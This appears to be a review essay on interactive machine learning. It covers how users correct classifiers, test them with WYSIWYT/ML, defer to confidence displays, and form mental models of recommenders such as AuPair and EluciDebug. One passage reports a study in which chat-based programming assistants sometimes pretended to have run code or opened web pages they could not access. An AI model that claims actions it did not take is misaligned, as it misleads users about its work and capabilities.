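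Their own algorithm classifies a new post by giving more influence to the training posts that resemble it, and it uses the user's highlights to adjust that resemblance. If the new post contains "hard disk", and the user has tied that phrase to computers, training posts about computers count as closer to it and those on the other three topics as further away. The phrase's value in the new post counts in full towards computers, and a third of it counts against each of the other topics. The highlight therefore affects the classification through posts whose topics are known, and the ordinary similarity between posts still counts.

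This algorithm sorted posts significantly better with people's highlights than without them. A rival method, based on a support vector machine, a standard type of classifier, also improved on average, but the highlights made its results worse for more participants, and its largest losses were bigger. Since both methods used the same highlights, the difference came from the algorithms. The participants also gave useful corrections without seeing any of the program's rules or predictions, which suggests that people don't always need runtime information to correct a classifier well.

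The newsgroup task was easier, though. Most people know which words go with medicine or outer space, but it is less obvious which words show that someone has just gained information. Even on these familiar topics, none of the 43 participants chose the word "writes", the best single clue to the medicine posts. On average, their features carried less than half as much information about the topics as the statistically best ones. But about 40% of their features, including phrases and pairs of separated words, were new to the algorithm.

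Half an hour with AutoCoder may also have been too short for people to benefit much from its rules. *Cody* presents a later coding tool in which researchers write and edit rules while a model trains on their work. Qualitative researchers who used it for a week said in interviews that its suggestions improved the quality of their coding, but not their speed. They were judging their own work, and the study did not separate the effect of the rules from the effect of the model's predictions.

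Studies in which people receive advice from a program but don't correct the program are partly consistent with the AutoCoder result. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) reports that one team found explanations made people more likely to accept recommendations but didn't improve their performance more than a confidence figure did. Another team found that confidence figures changed which recommendations people accepted but didn't improve their decisions. A display can therefore change how people respond to a program without helping them see when it is wrong.

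### Letting the pie chart decide

The confidence chart was the most popular of the added displays. The designers meant it to draw attention to doubtful predictions, but some people used it differently. One participant said, "If I was undecided, the pie would help me decide." Another felt obliged to agree with the program. A third used the popularity bar as a target and tried to teach the computer to use the codes equally often, although the transcripts didn't require this.

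The first of these habits is a particular problem in a system that learns from its user. Suppose AutoCoder is 55% confident that a segment shows information gained. The user can't decide, looks at the chart and assigns that code. The program treats its own guess as a human judgement and learns from it, so it will probably be more confident about the next segment with similar words, even though nobody has supplied any new knowledge about the transcript.

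This effect would largely not show up in the F1 comparison, because both classifiers learned from the codes a person assigned, including any copied from the program. The 18% gain shows the value of the highlighted phrases, but it doesn't show whether the confidence chart made people's labels better or worse.

Later experiments suggest that the participant with the pie chart was not unusual. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) looked at cases in which 27 people's first answers differed from an AI system's. The odds that they would switch to the system's answer fell by about 42% with each one-point increase in confidence in their own answer, on a five-point scale. The analysis was small and exploratory, but it fits what happened with AutoCoder, whose users had learned the codes half an hour earlier and had good reason to be unsure. A researcher who had designed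 the codes might defer less to the system.

A system's displayed confidence can also change how sure people feel. In *As Confidence Aligns* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2025), 270 people predicted strangers' incomes, first alone, then with an AI system that showed its confidence, then alone again. Their confidence in their own answers moved towards the system's and stayed closer to it after the system was gone. The shift was smaller when they learned straight away whether each answer was right. Someone coding a new transcript gets no such feedback, because there is no answer key.

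If the chart shows the wrong level of certainty, few people are likely to notice. In *Understanding the Effects of Miscalibrated AI Confidence on User Trust* (2024), only 26% of the people who worked with an overconfident system recognised it as overconfident. The rate of misuse (relying on the system when it was wrong) was 41% in this group, compared with 28% among people whose system reported its confidence accurately. Naive Bayes is prone to overconfidence because it counts related words as separate pieces of evidence. A pie chart can therefore accurately show the probabilities the program calculated and still make a prediction look more reliable than it is.

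In the closest modern counterpart to AutoCoder's task, people deferred heavily to a model's suggestions. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, hired 410 people online to label excerpts from community conversations using a codebook. In the main experiment, on conversations about health and vaccines in New York, groups of five labelled each excerpt and a majority decided. When the groups worked without help, their decisions matched 40% of the labels that the language model GPT-4 had suggested. When they could see the suggestions, their decisions matched 81% to 87%, depending on how the screen presented the suggestions. Seeing the suggestions made people more confident but no faster.

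The suggestions changed what a researcher would have concluded from the conversations. Without them, the groups found four excerpts in which someone based a vaccine decision on data, and with them they found 19. The suggestions also raised the model's apparent accuracy. Its labels were the same in both comparisons, but its average F1 score was 0.47 against the labels of people who had not seen its suggestions and 0.79 against the labels of people who had. Schroeder and colleagues caution that experts, or people with ties to the community, might have resisted the suggestions more. One precaution is to have people code a sample of segments before they see any predictions, and to keep that sample out of the training data, so that at least some of the labels used to judge the program are independent of it.

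## WYSIWYT/ML: testing an assistant without reading its explanations

A researcher who lets AutoCoder finish coding a transcript has to decide how much to trust the result. Reading the rules behind each prediction takes time and, as the AutoCoder experiment suggests, may not help. The researcher could instead check a few well-chosen predictions, mark each one right or wrong, and use the marks to judge where the program is reliable.

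*Where Are My Intelligent Assistant's Mistakes?* (Kulesza, Burnett and colleagues, 2011) presents WYSIWYT/ML, a system for testing an intelligent assistant. The name is short for "What You See Is What You Test for Machine Learning" and comes from an earlier method for testing spreadsheets. The paper's example is Adam, an ethnographer whose assistant has learned to code transcripts the way he does. Wrong codes could invalidate his findings, so he wants to find the assistant's mistakes before he relies on it.

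Groce and colleagues later defined the terms formally. A test case is an item together with the label that the classifier gave it. A test is the user's explicit decision that the label is right or wrong, and a failure is a test in which the user decides it is wrong. A surprise failure is one in which the classifier had high confidence in its label. They considered every confidence level above 50% as a possible cut-off, because below that level the label is at least as likely to be wrong as right by the classifier's own figures. Some surprise failures are expected even when the confidence figures are accurate, because about ten out of 100 predictions made with 90% confidence should be wrong.

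### Testing is not active learning

Active learning is also based on asking a person to judge selected items: a learning algorithm chooses examples for the person to label. In an example from Settles (2009), *Active Learning Literature Survey*, a classifier of posts about baseball and hockey reached 81% accuracy after training on 30 posts chosen because the algorithm was least certain about them, compared with 73% after training on 30 randomly chosen posts.

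In active learning, the system starts the exchange and the classifier improves, whereas in testing, the user starts it and learns where the classifier works and where it doesn't. The two overlap in practice. WYSIWYT/ML also trains the classifier on predictions the user has marked as right, and one of its ways of choosing items is the one in Settles's example. But a user who wants to know when to rely on a system also needs to see its confident mistakes, which an algorithm that selects only low-confidence cases will miss.

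### Three ways to choose what to check

Research on spreadsheets suggests that people will judge only a small number of test cases, perhaps fewer than ten. Groce and colleagues therefore wanted short lists that contained as many failures as possible. They also wanted methods that worked with almost any learning algorithm and ran fast enough for an email program. They proposed three:

- *Lowest confidence* puts the least certain predictions at the top of the list. A message whose most likely topic has a probability of 30% comes before one with a probability of 95%.
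- *Greatest distance* starts with the messages that are least like the training data, judging by the words they have in common. If the classifier has never learned from anything similar, it may not have a good basis for its prediction.
- *Fewest relevant features* uses the 20 words that are most informative about the topics, and starts with the messages that contain the fewest of them.

The prototype marked high-priority messages with a bright green square. The square contained a pie chart of the topic probabilities, a fishbowl that was fuller for more unusual messages, or the number of relevant words. The pie chart showed the same kind of runtime information as AutoCoder. These symbols showed why a message was worth checking, and users could understand that reason without knowing how the classifier chose the message's topic.

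### How many failures a short list contains

Suppose Adam's assistant is 80% accurate. If he checks 25 predictions at random, he should find about 5 failures. Groce and colleagues report that, even for a classifier this accurate, their best methods can produce lists of 5 to 25 items in which 80% are failures. Adam could then find about 20 failures by checking a list of 25 items, while finding that many at random would take about 100 checks. At 11 seconds per check, roughly the pace of participants in the user study described below, the list would take him under 5 minutes and the random checks about 18.

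These rates come from automated experiments on three collections of newsgroup posts, news stories and Enron emails. The researchers trained naive Bayes classifiers and support vector machines on 100 to 2,000 items at a time, and used the collections' existing labels in place of a user's judgement. All three methods found significantly more failures than random checks in all six combinations of algorithm and collection. Lowest confidence performed best in five of them, and greatest distance in the sixth. The most accurate classifier, trained on news stories, was wrong only 3.5% of the time, yet 63% of the items chosen by lowest confidence were failures.

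The researchers also simulated what people might do without guidance, such as checking a typical example of each topic or messages full of words strongly tied to one topic. These strategies usually did no better than random checks and sometimes did worse, since even a poor classifier tends to get such messages right.

Later work suggests that sorting by confidence also works for neural networks, which Groce and colleagues did not test. In *Simple Techniques Work Surprisingly Well for Neural Network Test Prioritization*, Weiss and Tonella (2022) found that it performed about as well as the best of the more elaborate methods they compared.

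Adam should not use such a list to estimate his assistant's overall accuracy. If he finds 20 failures in 25 checks, the assistant may still be right 80% of the time, because the items were chosen as likely failures. Other ways of choosing items can make a system look more accurate than it is. Asgari, Olsthoorn and Panichella (2026), in *Test Case Selection for Deep Neural Networks*, measured how well selection methods found failures and estimated accuracy on 17 language models fine-tuned to classify computer code. In one task, 200 random checks found about 80 failures and the best selection method found 126. The methods that estimated accuracy best on this task found no more failures than random checks did. The method that found the most failures varied from task to task. A user who wants to know both how often a system fails and where it fails may therefore need two samples, one of them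 random.

### Confident mistakes

Sorting by lowest confidence can't find surprise failures efficiently because it puts them last. If the assistant is 95% confident in a wrong code, that prediction will be near the bottom of the list, and Adam will probably stop before he gets there. In the automated experiments, this method lost all its effectiveness when the researchers counted only high-confidence failures.

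The other two methods can do better because they do not depend on the classifier's confidence. A message can be unlike anything in the training data and still contain a word or two that push the classifier strongly towards one topic. For classifiers trained on 2,000 items, greatest distance found significantly more surprise failures than random checks in three of the six combinations, at every cut-off for "surprise" from 50% to 90%. Fewest relevant features did so in two combinations, at some cut-offs.

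Greatest distance did poorly with naive Bayes on the newsgroup posts. Groce and colleagues suggest that many of these newsgroups overlap, so most failures involved ambiguous messages rather than unusual ones. None of the three methods dependably detects surprise failures. Random checks at least find them at about the rate they occur, but that can be very slow.

Researchers have described the same problem in other systems. *Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World* (2016) gives the example of an image classifier that confidently labels a white dog as a cat. In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (2025), Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues took questions that language models could reliably answer, put them into slightly different prompts, such as one written in a childlike tone, and collected the wrong answers. Between 10% and 40% of these had confidence above the threshold that best separated wrong answers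 from right ones. Someone who checked only answers below that threshold would have missed them.

### Ten minutes with 200 messages

To test whether these methods help people, Kulesza and colleagues recruited 48 participants, mostly students, with little or no training in computer science. Each participant used four versions of the prototype for ten minutes each. Three versions each used a different selection method, and the fourth gave no guidance. In each session, the participant looked for mistakes among 200 newsgroup messages that a classifier had sorted into cars, motorcycles, computers and religion. The classifier was 85% accurate, so it had misclassified 30 of the messages.

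| Version | Failures found (of 30) | Helpfulness (of 7) | Perceived success (of 21) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest confidence | 12.2 | 5.3 | 13.4 |
| Greatest distance | 10.3 | 5.0 | 13.3 |
| Fewest relevant features | 10.0 | 4.6 | 14.0 |
| No guidance | 6.5 | 2.9 | 11.4 |

These are averages. Every guided version was significantly better than the unguided one on all three measures. With the lowest-confidence version, participants found nearly twice as many failures as they did without guidance, but they still missed more than half. They felt most successful with the version that counted relevant features, although they found slightly fewer failures with it than with the other two guided versions. Unlike the unguided version, the guided ones also marked some messages automatically, so we can't tell from the study how much of the improvement came from the choice of messages.

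One of the hardest failures to find was a short message asking for information about a group called Mission Aviation Fellowship. It belonged under religion, but the classifier had confidently put it under computers. Among participants whose set included the message, 9 of 24 found it using the lowest-confidence method and 11 of 25 using the greatest-distance method, since it looked fairly similar to other messages about computers. With the fewest-relevant-features method, 19 of 23 found it, because it contained none of the 20 relevant words and so had the highest priority. The researchers picked out this one message for its difficulty, and surprise failures were too rare in sets of this size for a statistical comparison. Still, the example supports their suggestion to combine the methods.

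### Extending one judgement to similar messages

When a user marks a prediction, WYSIWYT/ML also copies the mark to similar messages with the same predicted topic and shows the copies in grey. A bar shows test coverage, the share of predictions marked by either the user or the system.

In an example from Groce and colleagues, a classifier has made ten predictions. Nine are for very similar items and have the same label, and the tenth item is different. Coverage is 90% if the user checks one of the nine, but 10% if she checks only the tenth. If one of the nine had received a different label, a judgement about it would not apply to the other eight, because the classifier may have treated it differently.

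The researchers tested the assumption that similar items share the same faults. They corrected some failures and retrained the classifiers. Items similar to a corrected failure were roughly twice as likely as random items to change from a wrong label to a right one.

In the user study, participants judged an average of 55 predictions in ten minutes, and the system extended those judgements to another 62, so that an average of 117 out of 200 were assessed. When the researchers later applied the participants' judgements to a larger set of 1,448 messages, coverage averaged 623 messages.

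The copied marks were less informative than these totals suggest. The system's approvals were right 92% of the time, the same rate as the participants' own, and Kulesza and colleagues concluded that people could safely skip those messages. But the classifier was already right about 85% of the time, so approving messages at random would have been right almost as often. The system copied about 55 approvals per session. If 8% were wrong, four or five misclassified messages per session had a grey tick beside them, which would discourage users from looking at them again.

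The system's copied disapprovals were much worse. Only 19% were right, not much above the roughly 15% of all messages that were failures. The errors came partly from the marks that the system copied. Participants' "maybe wrong" marks were right only 43% of the time, and pilot interviews suggested that people used them as reminders to come back to a message. But the copies of firm "wrong" marks were just as unreliable. There were only about seven copied disapprovals per session, so they took up little of users' time.

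The system's definition of "similar" was also very loose. It used cosine similarity, which runs from 0 for two messages with no words in common to 1 for two with the same words in the same proportions, and copied a mark whenever the score was above 0.05. With plain word counts, two messages of 20 distinct words each would score 0.05 if they shared one word and 0.1 if they shared two, so two shared words would be enough to count as similar. The researchers had chosen the threshold in pilot tests and suggested changing it for disapprovals.

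High coverage does not mean that a user has found most of the failures, either. In *Mini-Crowdsourcing End-User Assessment of Intelligent Assistants* (2011), Shinsel, Kulesza and colleagues gave 48 people a similar task. Those who worked through the high-priority messages found more failures but had lower coverage. The messages most worth checking are often unusual, so a judgement about one of them extends to few others.

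Shinsel and colleagues also showed participants the marks of other people who had tested the same messages. Total failures found rose from 12.7 for people working alone to 21.8 with six others' marks and 24.1 with eleven. However, the group of six had also approved an average of 8.2 wrong predictions, compared with 6.9 for the group of eleven, in which a majority more often outvoted a mistaken judgement. This kind of help suits an assistant that a family or research team shares, but it would do little for a personal classifier like Alice's.

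### Finding a failure without knowing its cause

A participant who found the message about Mission Aviation Fellowship knew that it was in the wrong category, but not which words had put it there. The marks repair the classifier slowly, by giving it more training examples. Participants' 55 judgements raised its accuracy by an average of 3%. In another study that Kulesza and colleagues cite, people spent ten minutes entering about 32 words and phrases that indicated a topic, and accuracy rose by 5%. The studies differed in other ways, so the comparison is rough.

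Kulesza and colleagues therefore intended testing to be used alongside feature-based feedback. In an example from Groce and colleagues, a user tests an email program and finds that it often treats friend requests and other messages about social networks as spam. The user corrects the features behind those predictions, then tests again to see whether the mistakes are gone and whether the correction caused new ones.

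WYSIWYT/ML can also help after the first round of testing. If new messages arrive that are unlike any the user has checked, or if the classifier changes a label that the user's marks had covered, coverage falls and the user can see that more testing may be needed. Participants in the user study made only a first assessment, in ten-minute sessions with other people's messages, so the study could not show whether people would keep testing an assistant they used every day.

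## Two music recommenders: how explanations shape what users believe

People who use a system every day form beliefs about how it works, whether or not they test it. In *How it Works*, Tullio, Dey and colleagues (2007) followed eight office workers for six weeks to see how such beliefs develop. The workers reported to four managers in a university's human resources department. A screen outside each manager's door showed a colour, from red for busy to green for free to talk. A program chose the colour from cues such as typing and the sound of conversation. It had been trained for three months on the managers' hourly reports of how interruptible they were. For half of the workers, the screen also listed up to three cues behind the current colour, such as "talking detected".

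In weekly interviews, the workers named fewer and fewer things the system might be sensing. They still named about two correct ones, so a larger share of their answers was right. Their reasons were not always good. One correctly ruled out cameras because they were "too Big Brother". Another had a conversation in her manager's office, saw no change on the screen and concluded that the system did not use sound, which it did. Her test was sensible, but a single trial could show only that sound had not changed the colour that time.

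The workers' ideas about how the system turned these signs into a colour hardly changed. Two thought it followed a list of yes-or-no rules, and two thought it recognised activities and ranked them by importance. Three thought it compared the current level of activity with an average, which was closest to the truth. The eighth believed throughout that the managers set the colour by hand. When the screen was red although the manager was free, this worker suggested that the manager had finished her work but "hadn't hit the key". This worker's screen listed the signs behind each colour, but to the worker they seemed to be a justification for the manager's choice.

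The list of signs made no visible difference to the other workers' ideas either. Two of the three people whose ideas were most accurate had never seen it. With four people in each group, the study could easily have missed a modest benefit. Tullio and colleagues suspected that the list was too low-level, because it did not show how the system combined the signs or what it had learned during training.

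### Fifteen extra minutes on how the radio works

For their 2012 study, Kulesza and colleagues built an internet radio service called AuPair and taught people how it worked before they started using it. A listener starts a station by naming an artist and then corrects what it plays. The listener can rate a song, say that it is too mellow, ask for more garage rock or ban music from the 1980s.

Only one of the 62 participants was familiar with computer science. A group of 32 had a 15-minute tutorial on how to use AuPair. The other 30 had the same tutorial plus 15 minutes on how AuPair works. They learned, for example, that it finds similar artists by comparing the words that describe them in sources such as music charts and Facebook pages, and that it gives distinctive words more weight. So a listener who likes the Beatles can steer a station better with "Merseybeat" than with "oldies", which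 fits far too many artists. Everyone then used AuPair on their own for five days, during which it did not explain its choices.

To measure understanding, the researchers asked the same six multiple-choice questions on the first and last days. Each question described a goal, such as hearing more artists like the Beatles, and offered four possible actions. Participants chose the best one and reported how many of the options they had been able to rule out. The comprehension score is

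score = sum over the six questions of (correctness × confidence)

Correctness is 1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one, and confidence runs from 1 to 4. The score runs from −24, for someone who is always certain and always wrong, to +24, for someone who is always certain and always right. A person who is certain every time but gets two questions wrong scores 16 − 8 = 8. Someone who picks at random will be right about one time in four and will average −3 with the lowest confidence and −12 with the highest, because wrong answers lower the score more when confidence is high.

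Even a correct answer to a multiple-choice question may not show much understanding. *Spotting (and Missing) Algorithmic Bias* (2026) asked people both to pick the definition of a fairness measure and to explain the measure in their own words. Of the 40 people who picked the correct definition, 16 scored zero on the explanation.

The AuPair users who had learned how it works scored significantly higher on understanding than the others on both days, even when the researchers left confidence out of the score. Five days of use did not significantly improve either group's average score, but the untaught group became more confident. On the first day, its members rated their confidence in their own account of the recommender at an average of 4.5 out of 7, compared with 5.6 in the taught group. By the last day, the averages were nearly equal, at 5.25 for the untaught group and 5.3 for the taught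 group.

Kulesza and colleagues concluded that the untaught listeners had convinced themselves they were right. They did not report a test of the rise, so its size is uncertain. But little in those five days would have corrected a false belief, because nobody told participants how they had done on the questions and AuPair did not explain why it chose its songs.

### Whether the effort was worthwhile

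Only the listener can judge whether a station suits their taste, so the researchers asked participants whether the result was worth the effort of adjusting AuPair. People with higher comprehension scores were not noticeably more positive. Those whose scores improved more over the five days tended to be more positive, but the relationship was weak, with improvement accounting for about 7% of the variation in answers (R² = .07). A similar relationship between improvement and satisfaction narrowly missed statistical significance, and the taught group was not significantly more satisfied than the other group.

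The result for effort (p = .041) was just under the usual threshold of .05 and came from one of nine related tests in the paper, so it could easily be a coincidence. The music may also have influenced the answers more than the corrections did. AuPair's library came from the research team's own collections and covered about 5,300 artists, and some listeners complained that it lacked what they wanted.

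The direction of cause and effect is also unclear. In the taught group, people whose understanding improved more also used AuPair's controls more. The researchers took this as a sign that better understanding helped people correct the recommender. They thought it less likely that using the controls improved understanding, because the untaught group showed no such pattern. But being told how AuPair works may have helped the taught group learn more from experimenting with the controls.

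The tutorial had a clearer effect on people's general confidence with computers. By the end, 22 of the 30 taught participants had become more confident that they could solve problems with unfamiliar software, compared with 16 of the other 32. The taught group did not find AuPair more mentally demanding than the untaught group did. When participants chose adjectives to describe it, the untaught group's complaints included "confusing" and "overwhelming", while the taught group's included "simplistic" and "annoying".

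Kulesza and colleagues' 2015 paper on EluciDebug overstates the 2012 results. It cites the AuPair study for a "linear correlation" between the quality of people's mental models and their ability to control the recommender. But the study found a relationship only between improvement in people's mental models and their opinion of the effort, rather than how well they controlled the radio.

### Four sets of explanation sheets

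AuPair's users learned from a human tutor, which most software cannot provide, so Kulesza and colleagues studied in 2013 what a written explanation should contain. Their recommender started with five artists named by the participant. From 200,000 users of the music site Last.fm, it found the 15 whose listening overlapped most with that list and took 20 more artists from their favourites. To choose among 500 popular songs by those artists, a hundred decision trees each voted on every song, and the system used the share of votes in favour as its confidence.

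Seventeen people with no computer science background listened to up to eight recommended songs. They could consult printed explanation sheets, and after each song a researcher asked them why they thought the system had chosen it.

The researchers varied soundness by changing the sheet about the song. The most accurate version showed four of the hundred real trees. A less accurate one showed a single tree trained to imitate the hundred trees' predictions, and the least accurate showed an imitation tree with only one feature. To vary completeness, they added or removed other kinds of information, but everyone had the full list of song features the recommender could use.

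| Version | People | Explanation of the song | Similar listeners shown | Confidence shown | Chart of the whole process |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound and complete | 4 | Four real trees | 15 | Yes | Yes |
| Medium on both | 5 | One imitation tree | 10 | Yes | No |
| Sound but incomplete | 4 | Four real trees | 5 | No | No |
| Complete but unsound | 4 | One-feature imitation tree | 15 | Yes | Yes |

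The researchers expected the sound and complete version to overload people and the medium version to strike the best balance. To score understanding, they subtracted each person's incorrect statements about the recommender from the correct ones and converted the result to a scale from 0 to 10. The highest score was 8.4, and three of the top four scores came from people with the sound and complete version. Most people with the medium version scored near the bottom. The complete but unsound version had the second-highest average score.

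Few participants looked at the chart of the whole process, but half of those who referred to it described the process correctly, a higher share than for any other sheet. Only two people mentioned the confidence figure. AutoCoder's users had liked confidence charts, but they were looking for mistakes to correct, while these listeners were trying to explain a choice.

The researchers estimated burden from ratings of mental demand, effort and frustration. They estimated benefit by asking whether the time would be worthwhile if the recommendations improved, and whether participants would spend as long learning about other recommenders. The complete but unsound version had the best balance of benefit over burden, more than three times as favourable as the medium version or the sound but incomplete one. People who saw the real trees expressed uncertainty or asked for more detail about twice as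 often as the others. One of them said near the end that she was "still trying to grasp" the sheet.

Trust followed a different pattern and was highest among people with the sound and complete sheets. The three lowest ratings came from people with the one-feature tree. One of them could not understand why the sheet repeatedly mentioned loudness but not features such as energy. This participant had no access to the real trees, but the explanation seemed too simple to be true.

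### Does completeness matter more than soundness?

Kulesza and colleagues concluded that completeness matters more. They suggested that if users will not put up with a full and accurate explanation, designers should simplify how it describes each decision before leaving parts of the system out of it.

Groups of four and five people are too small to establish this. Even if the sheets had made no difference, at least three of the top four scores would have gone to the same group about 12% of the time. The researchers called the study qualitative and did not present the differences as statistically tested. Among people given complete explanations, those with the real trees understood more and trusted their sheets more than those with the one-feature tree, which suggests that soundness also helps when an explanation is complete.

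The design makes it hard to separate the effects of soundness and length. The sheet with four real trees was both the most accurate and the longest, so people may have struggled with the amount of material. The paper reports that people with real trees consulted the process chart about half as often as people with the one-feature tree, and offers this as support for the idea that the trees drew attention away from other sheets. But only one of the two groups with real trees had received that chart, so the comparison is hard to interpret.

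The scoring may also have favoured complete explanations, since people with sheets on more parts of the system had more correct things to say about it. But this can't fully explain the difference, because people with the complete versions also made fewer false claims about features, an average of 4.6 compared with 6.3 in the other groups.

The study's most important limitation for explanatory debugging is that nobody corrected anything. Participants listened and explained, and they had to imagine the improvements when judging whether the effort was worthwhile. A short, false explanation of a song might seem worth the effort until someone tries to use it to fix the recommender. For example, if the sheet lists only danceability, a listener who dislikes the song has no reason to adjust tempo, even if tempo influenced most of the hundred trees.

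### Information the system does not have

All the listeners in the 2013 study thought at some point that the recommender used information it didn't have. They were also unsure whether their sheets covered everything important. Their average rating on this question was 13 out of 21, although those with the sound and complete version gave 18.

Users of chat assistants make similar assumptions. O'Brien, Santos Alves and colleagues (2025), in *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants*, screened 11,429 conversations about Python programming. In 450 of them, a user asked for something the assistant could not do, such as open a web page, run code or recall an earlier conversation. The researchers could not see what these users believed, and some may have been testing the assistant's limits.

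The music listeners could go back to their list, but the chat users depended on the assistant's reply, and it explicitly refused in only a minority of the 450 conversations. Sometimes it pretended to have done what the user asked, which seemed to confirm the user's mistaken belief that it could. Past experience is also an unreliable guide to what an assistant can do, because similar-looking assistants can have different abilities and the same product may gain new ones.

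The 2013 participants also had trouble judging what was wrong with an explanation. Kulesza and colleagues asked them separately whether the sheets were accurate and whether they included all the important information. People with the sound but incomplete version rated their sheets as slightly more accurate than complete, as they should have, but so did people with the complete but unsound version. Across the study, the two ratings differed by an average of only 1.5 points on a 21-point scale.

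This matters because users should look for what is missing from an incomplete explanation and can keep using the rest, but should stop relying on any part that is false. The listeners with the one-feature tree seem to have distrusted everything, including the accurate list of features and the accurate chart of the process. Others may make the opposite mistake and search for a missing detail that would make sense of a false explanation.

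### More detail in later experiments

Larger experiments have since tested whether more detailed explanations improve understanding. In *With Friends Like These, Who Needs Explanations?*, Waterschoot, Yera Toledo and colleagues (2025) showed 271 people how a program chose restaurants for groups of five friends, one of whom had different tastes from the rest. Depending on which of three rules it followed, the program chose the restaurant with the highest total rating, the one whose lowest rating was highest, or the one with the most ratings above 3 out of 5. Some participants saw only the friends' ratings and the program's choice. Others also saw a sentence explaining the choice, and a third group saw the ratings, the choice, the sentence and a chart.

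After six practice examples, participants had to predict the program's choice for new groups, find a change that would alter a choice, and spot wrong recommendations. They got 72% of these tasks right on average, and neither kind of explanation made a significant difference. The rule itself mattered more, as people did better with the rule that protects the least satisfied friend than with the one that counts ratings above 3.

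The ratings were all on the screen, so participants could work out a simple rule from examples, which they could not have done with a hundred decision trees. The result therefore does not directly contradict the 2013 study, but it suggests that an explanation adds little when people can already see the evidence and the outcome.

Participants also rated their own understanding lower after the six tasks than before. AuPair's untaught users had rated theirs higher after five days of using the radio without having to predict what it would do. Asking users to make a few predictions may therefore be an easy way to reveal gaps in their understanding that they don't notice in ordinary use.

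The kind of detail in an explanation can also matter. *Improving understanding and trust in AI* (2026) compared two explanations of what would have to change for a program to make a different prediction. One gave a single value and the other gave a range of values. Only the one with a range significantly improved both understanding and trust compared with no explanation.

In *Explanation Navigator*, Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026) examined why additional explanations can fail to correct a false belief. They interviewed nine people about a program that scored applications for a higher credit card limit. One explanation was a set of curves showing how an applicant's score would change if a single feature, such as the rate of on-time payments, changed. All nine tried to judge from the shape of the curves which features had contributed most to the current score. The curves cannot show this,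 because a steep curve means that changing the feature would have a large effect on the score, not that the feature's present value contributed a lot to it.

The researchers then showed participants two other explanations alongside the curves. One was a feature attribution, which scores how much each feature contributed to the prediction. Although these scores gave participants the answer, many kept their first interpretation of the curves. One participant saw that the attribution matched what they had inferred from the curves and took this as proof that the curves showed importance. Another found the attribution confusing and ignored it. A chat assistant that gave the right explanation on request did not reliably help either, because it never explained what was wrong with people's original inference.

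Xuan and colleagues therefore built an assistant that first tells users what the current explanation cannot show and why, then offers one that answers their question. They tested it online with 316 people, who then answered ten questions about new applicants without the assistant. The correct answer to six of the questions was "cannot tell from this explanation".

| Support during practice | Correct answers, feature attribution | Correct answers, curves |
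|---|---|---|
| Explanation with a short note | 49.3% | 40.1% |
| Assistant that states the explanation's limits | 61.5% | 49.2% |
| Assistant that also offers another explanation | 76.0% | 72.0% |

Part of the gain might come from the assistant encouraging people to answer "cannot tell" more often. But that habit would have lowered accuracy on questions the explanation could answer, and among people with the feature attribution, accuracy on those questions rose from 67.6% to 80.4%. People with an assistant also spent about six minutes longer on the study. No online group received extra explanations without the warning about limits, so the evidence that extra explanations alone are not enough comes from the nine interviews. Still, the finding suggests refining the advice from 2013. A complete explanation may need to include its own limits, since the 2013 participants had a full list of what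 the recommender used and still imagined that it used more.

### When better understanding does not help

*From Use to Oversight* (Rismani, Blodgett and colleagues, 2026) tested a lesson much like AuPair's on how a system works. The researchers showed 24 people a video on how to use an AI writing assistant, and another 24 a longer video that also explained how the assistant generates suggestions. Each participant then had 20 minutes to write a cover letter. The researchers had planted a spelling or grammar mistake in two of every five suggestions.

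People who saw the longer video did better on questions about how the assistant works and found it easier to use. They also accepted more faulty suggestions relative to the length of their letters, and their finished letters contained more errors. Ratings of the letters' relevance, flow and tone did not differ significantly. Rismani and colleagues suggest that people may have trusted the assistant too much because they felt they understood it.

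This is a reason for caution, but not yet a firm finding. The researchers analysed the accepted suggestions only after seeing the errors in the letters, and did not correct for the number of tests. Native English speakers made up 42% of the group shown the longer video and 67% of the other group, although further analysis did not show that this explained the difference. In a pilot with eight people, the difference was reversed, with mistakes in 11% of the suggestions accepted after the longer video and 22% of those accepted after the shorter one.

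The letter writers' lesson also had little to do with the fault. *People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms* (2026) argues that a mental model should be judged by how useful it is for a particular task. AuPair's users learned which words would change what the radio played, and they could use this when they corrected a station. The letter writers learned that a language model produces several suggestions and a filter removes some of them, which does little to help them notice a misspelled word.

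## EluciDebug: correcting a classifier by editing its explanation

In 2015, Kulesza and colleagues combined explanations with user corrections in EluciDebug. AuPair had let listeners correct their stations without explaining its choices, while the listeners in the 2013 study got explanations but had nothing to correct. EluciDebug looks like an email program with one folder per topic and sorts messages with naive Bayes.

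The 2010 proposal for explanatory debugging had given designers no rules to follow, so the 2015 paper began by setting out seven. Three concern explanations, which should be sound and complete but not overwhelm the user. The other four concern corrections. Users should be able to act on an explanation directly and undo anything they do, and the system should honour their feedback and show them even the small effects of that feedback.

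### A classifier small enough to show in full

EluciDebug's design put soundness first. Only the folder sizes and the word probabilities can change a naive Bayes prediction, so the program shows both beside each message. A cloud at the top contains the words in the message that the classifier uses. A word's colour shows which topic it favours, and its size shows how strongly. The program calculates the size by comparing the word's probability in the two topics and allowing for repeats. Below the cloud, a bar graph shows the folder sizes, and the last line shows how the two parts combine to give the program's confidence.

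Kulesza and colleagues suggest checking an explanation's soundness by seeing whether it accurately accounts for each term in the model's equation. A decision tree that imitates a neural network would fail this check because it describes a different model.

To make its explanations complete, EluciDebug covers five types of explanation from a list compiled by the researchers Lim and Dey: why the program made a prediction, what information it can use, how it combines that information, how certain the prediction is, and what would happen if something changed. Few people in the 2013 study had looked at the separate chart of the whole process, so EluciDebug includes that information in the explanation of each message. A panel called "Important words" lists every word the classifier uses. When a user types a word they might add, another panel immediately shows how many messages contain it, so they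 can see whether the word is rare before adding it.

The team's earlier email prototype had shown all this detail for thousands of words, and its users could not decide which one to change. Showing only the ten most important words would have made the explanation incomplete, so Kulesza and colleagues made the classifier smaller. They capped it at 50 words, then found in tests that its F1 score did not improve between 10 and 50. EluciDebug therefore starts with the ten words with the highest information gain, a measure of how much a word helps tell the topics apart. Users can add others.

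This solution depends on a task that can be done fairly well with ten words. In *Leveraging Explanations in Interactive Machine Learning*, Teso, Stammer and colleagues (2022) call explanatory debugging the first framework to explicitly use explanations when people train a model interactively. They also see a tension between its principles and conclude that no general method satisfies all of them.

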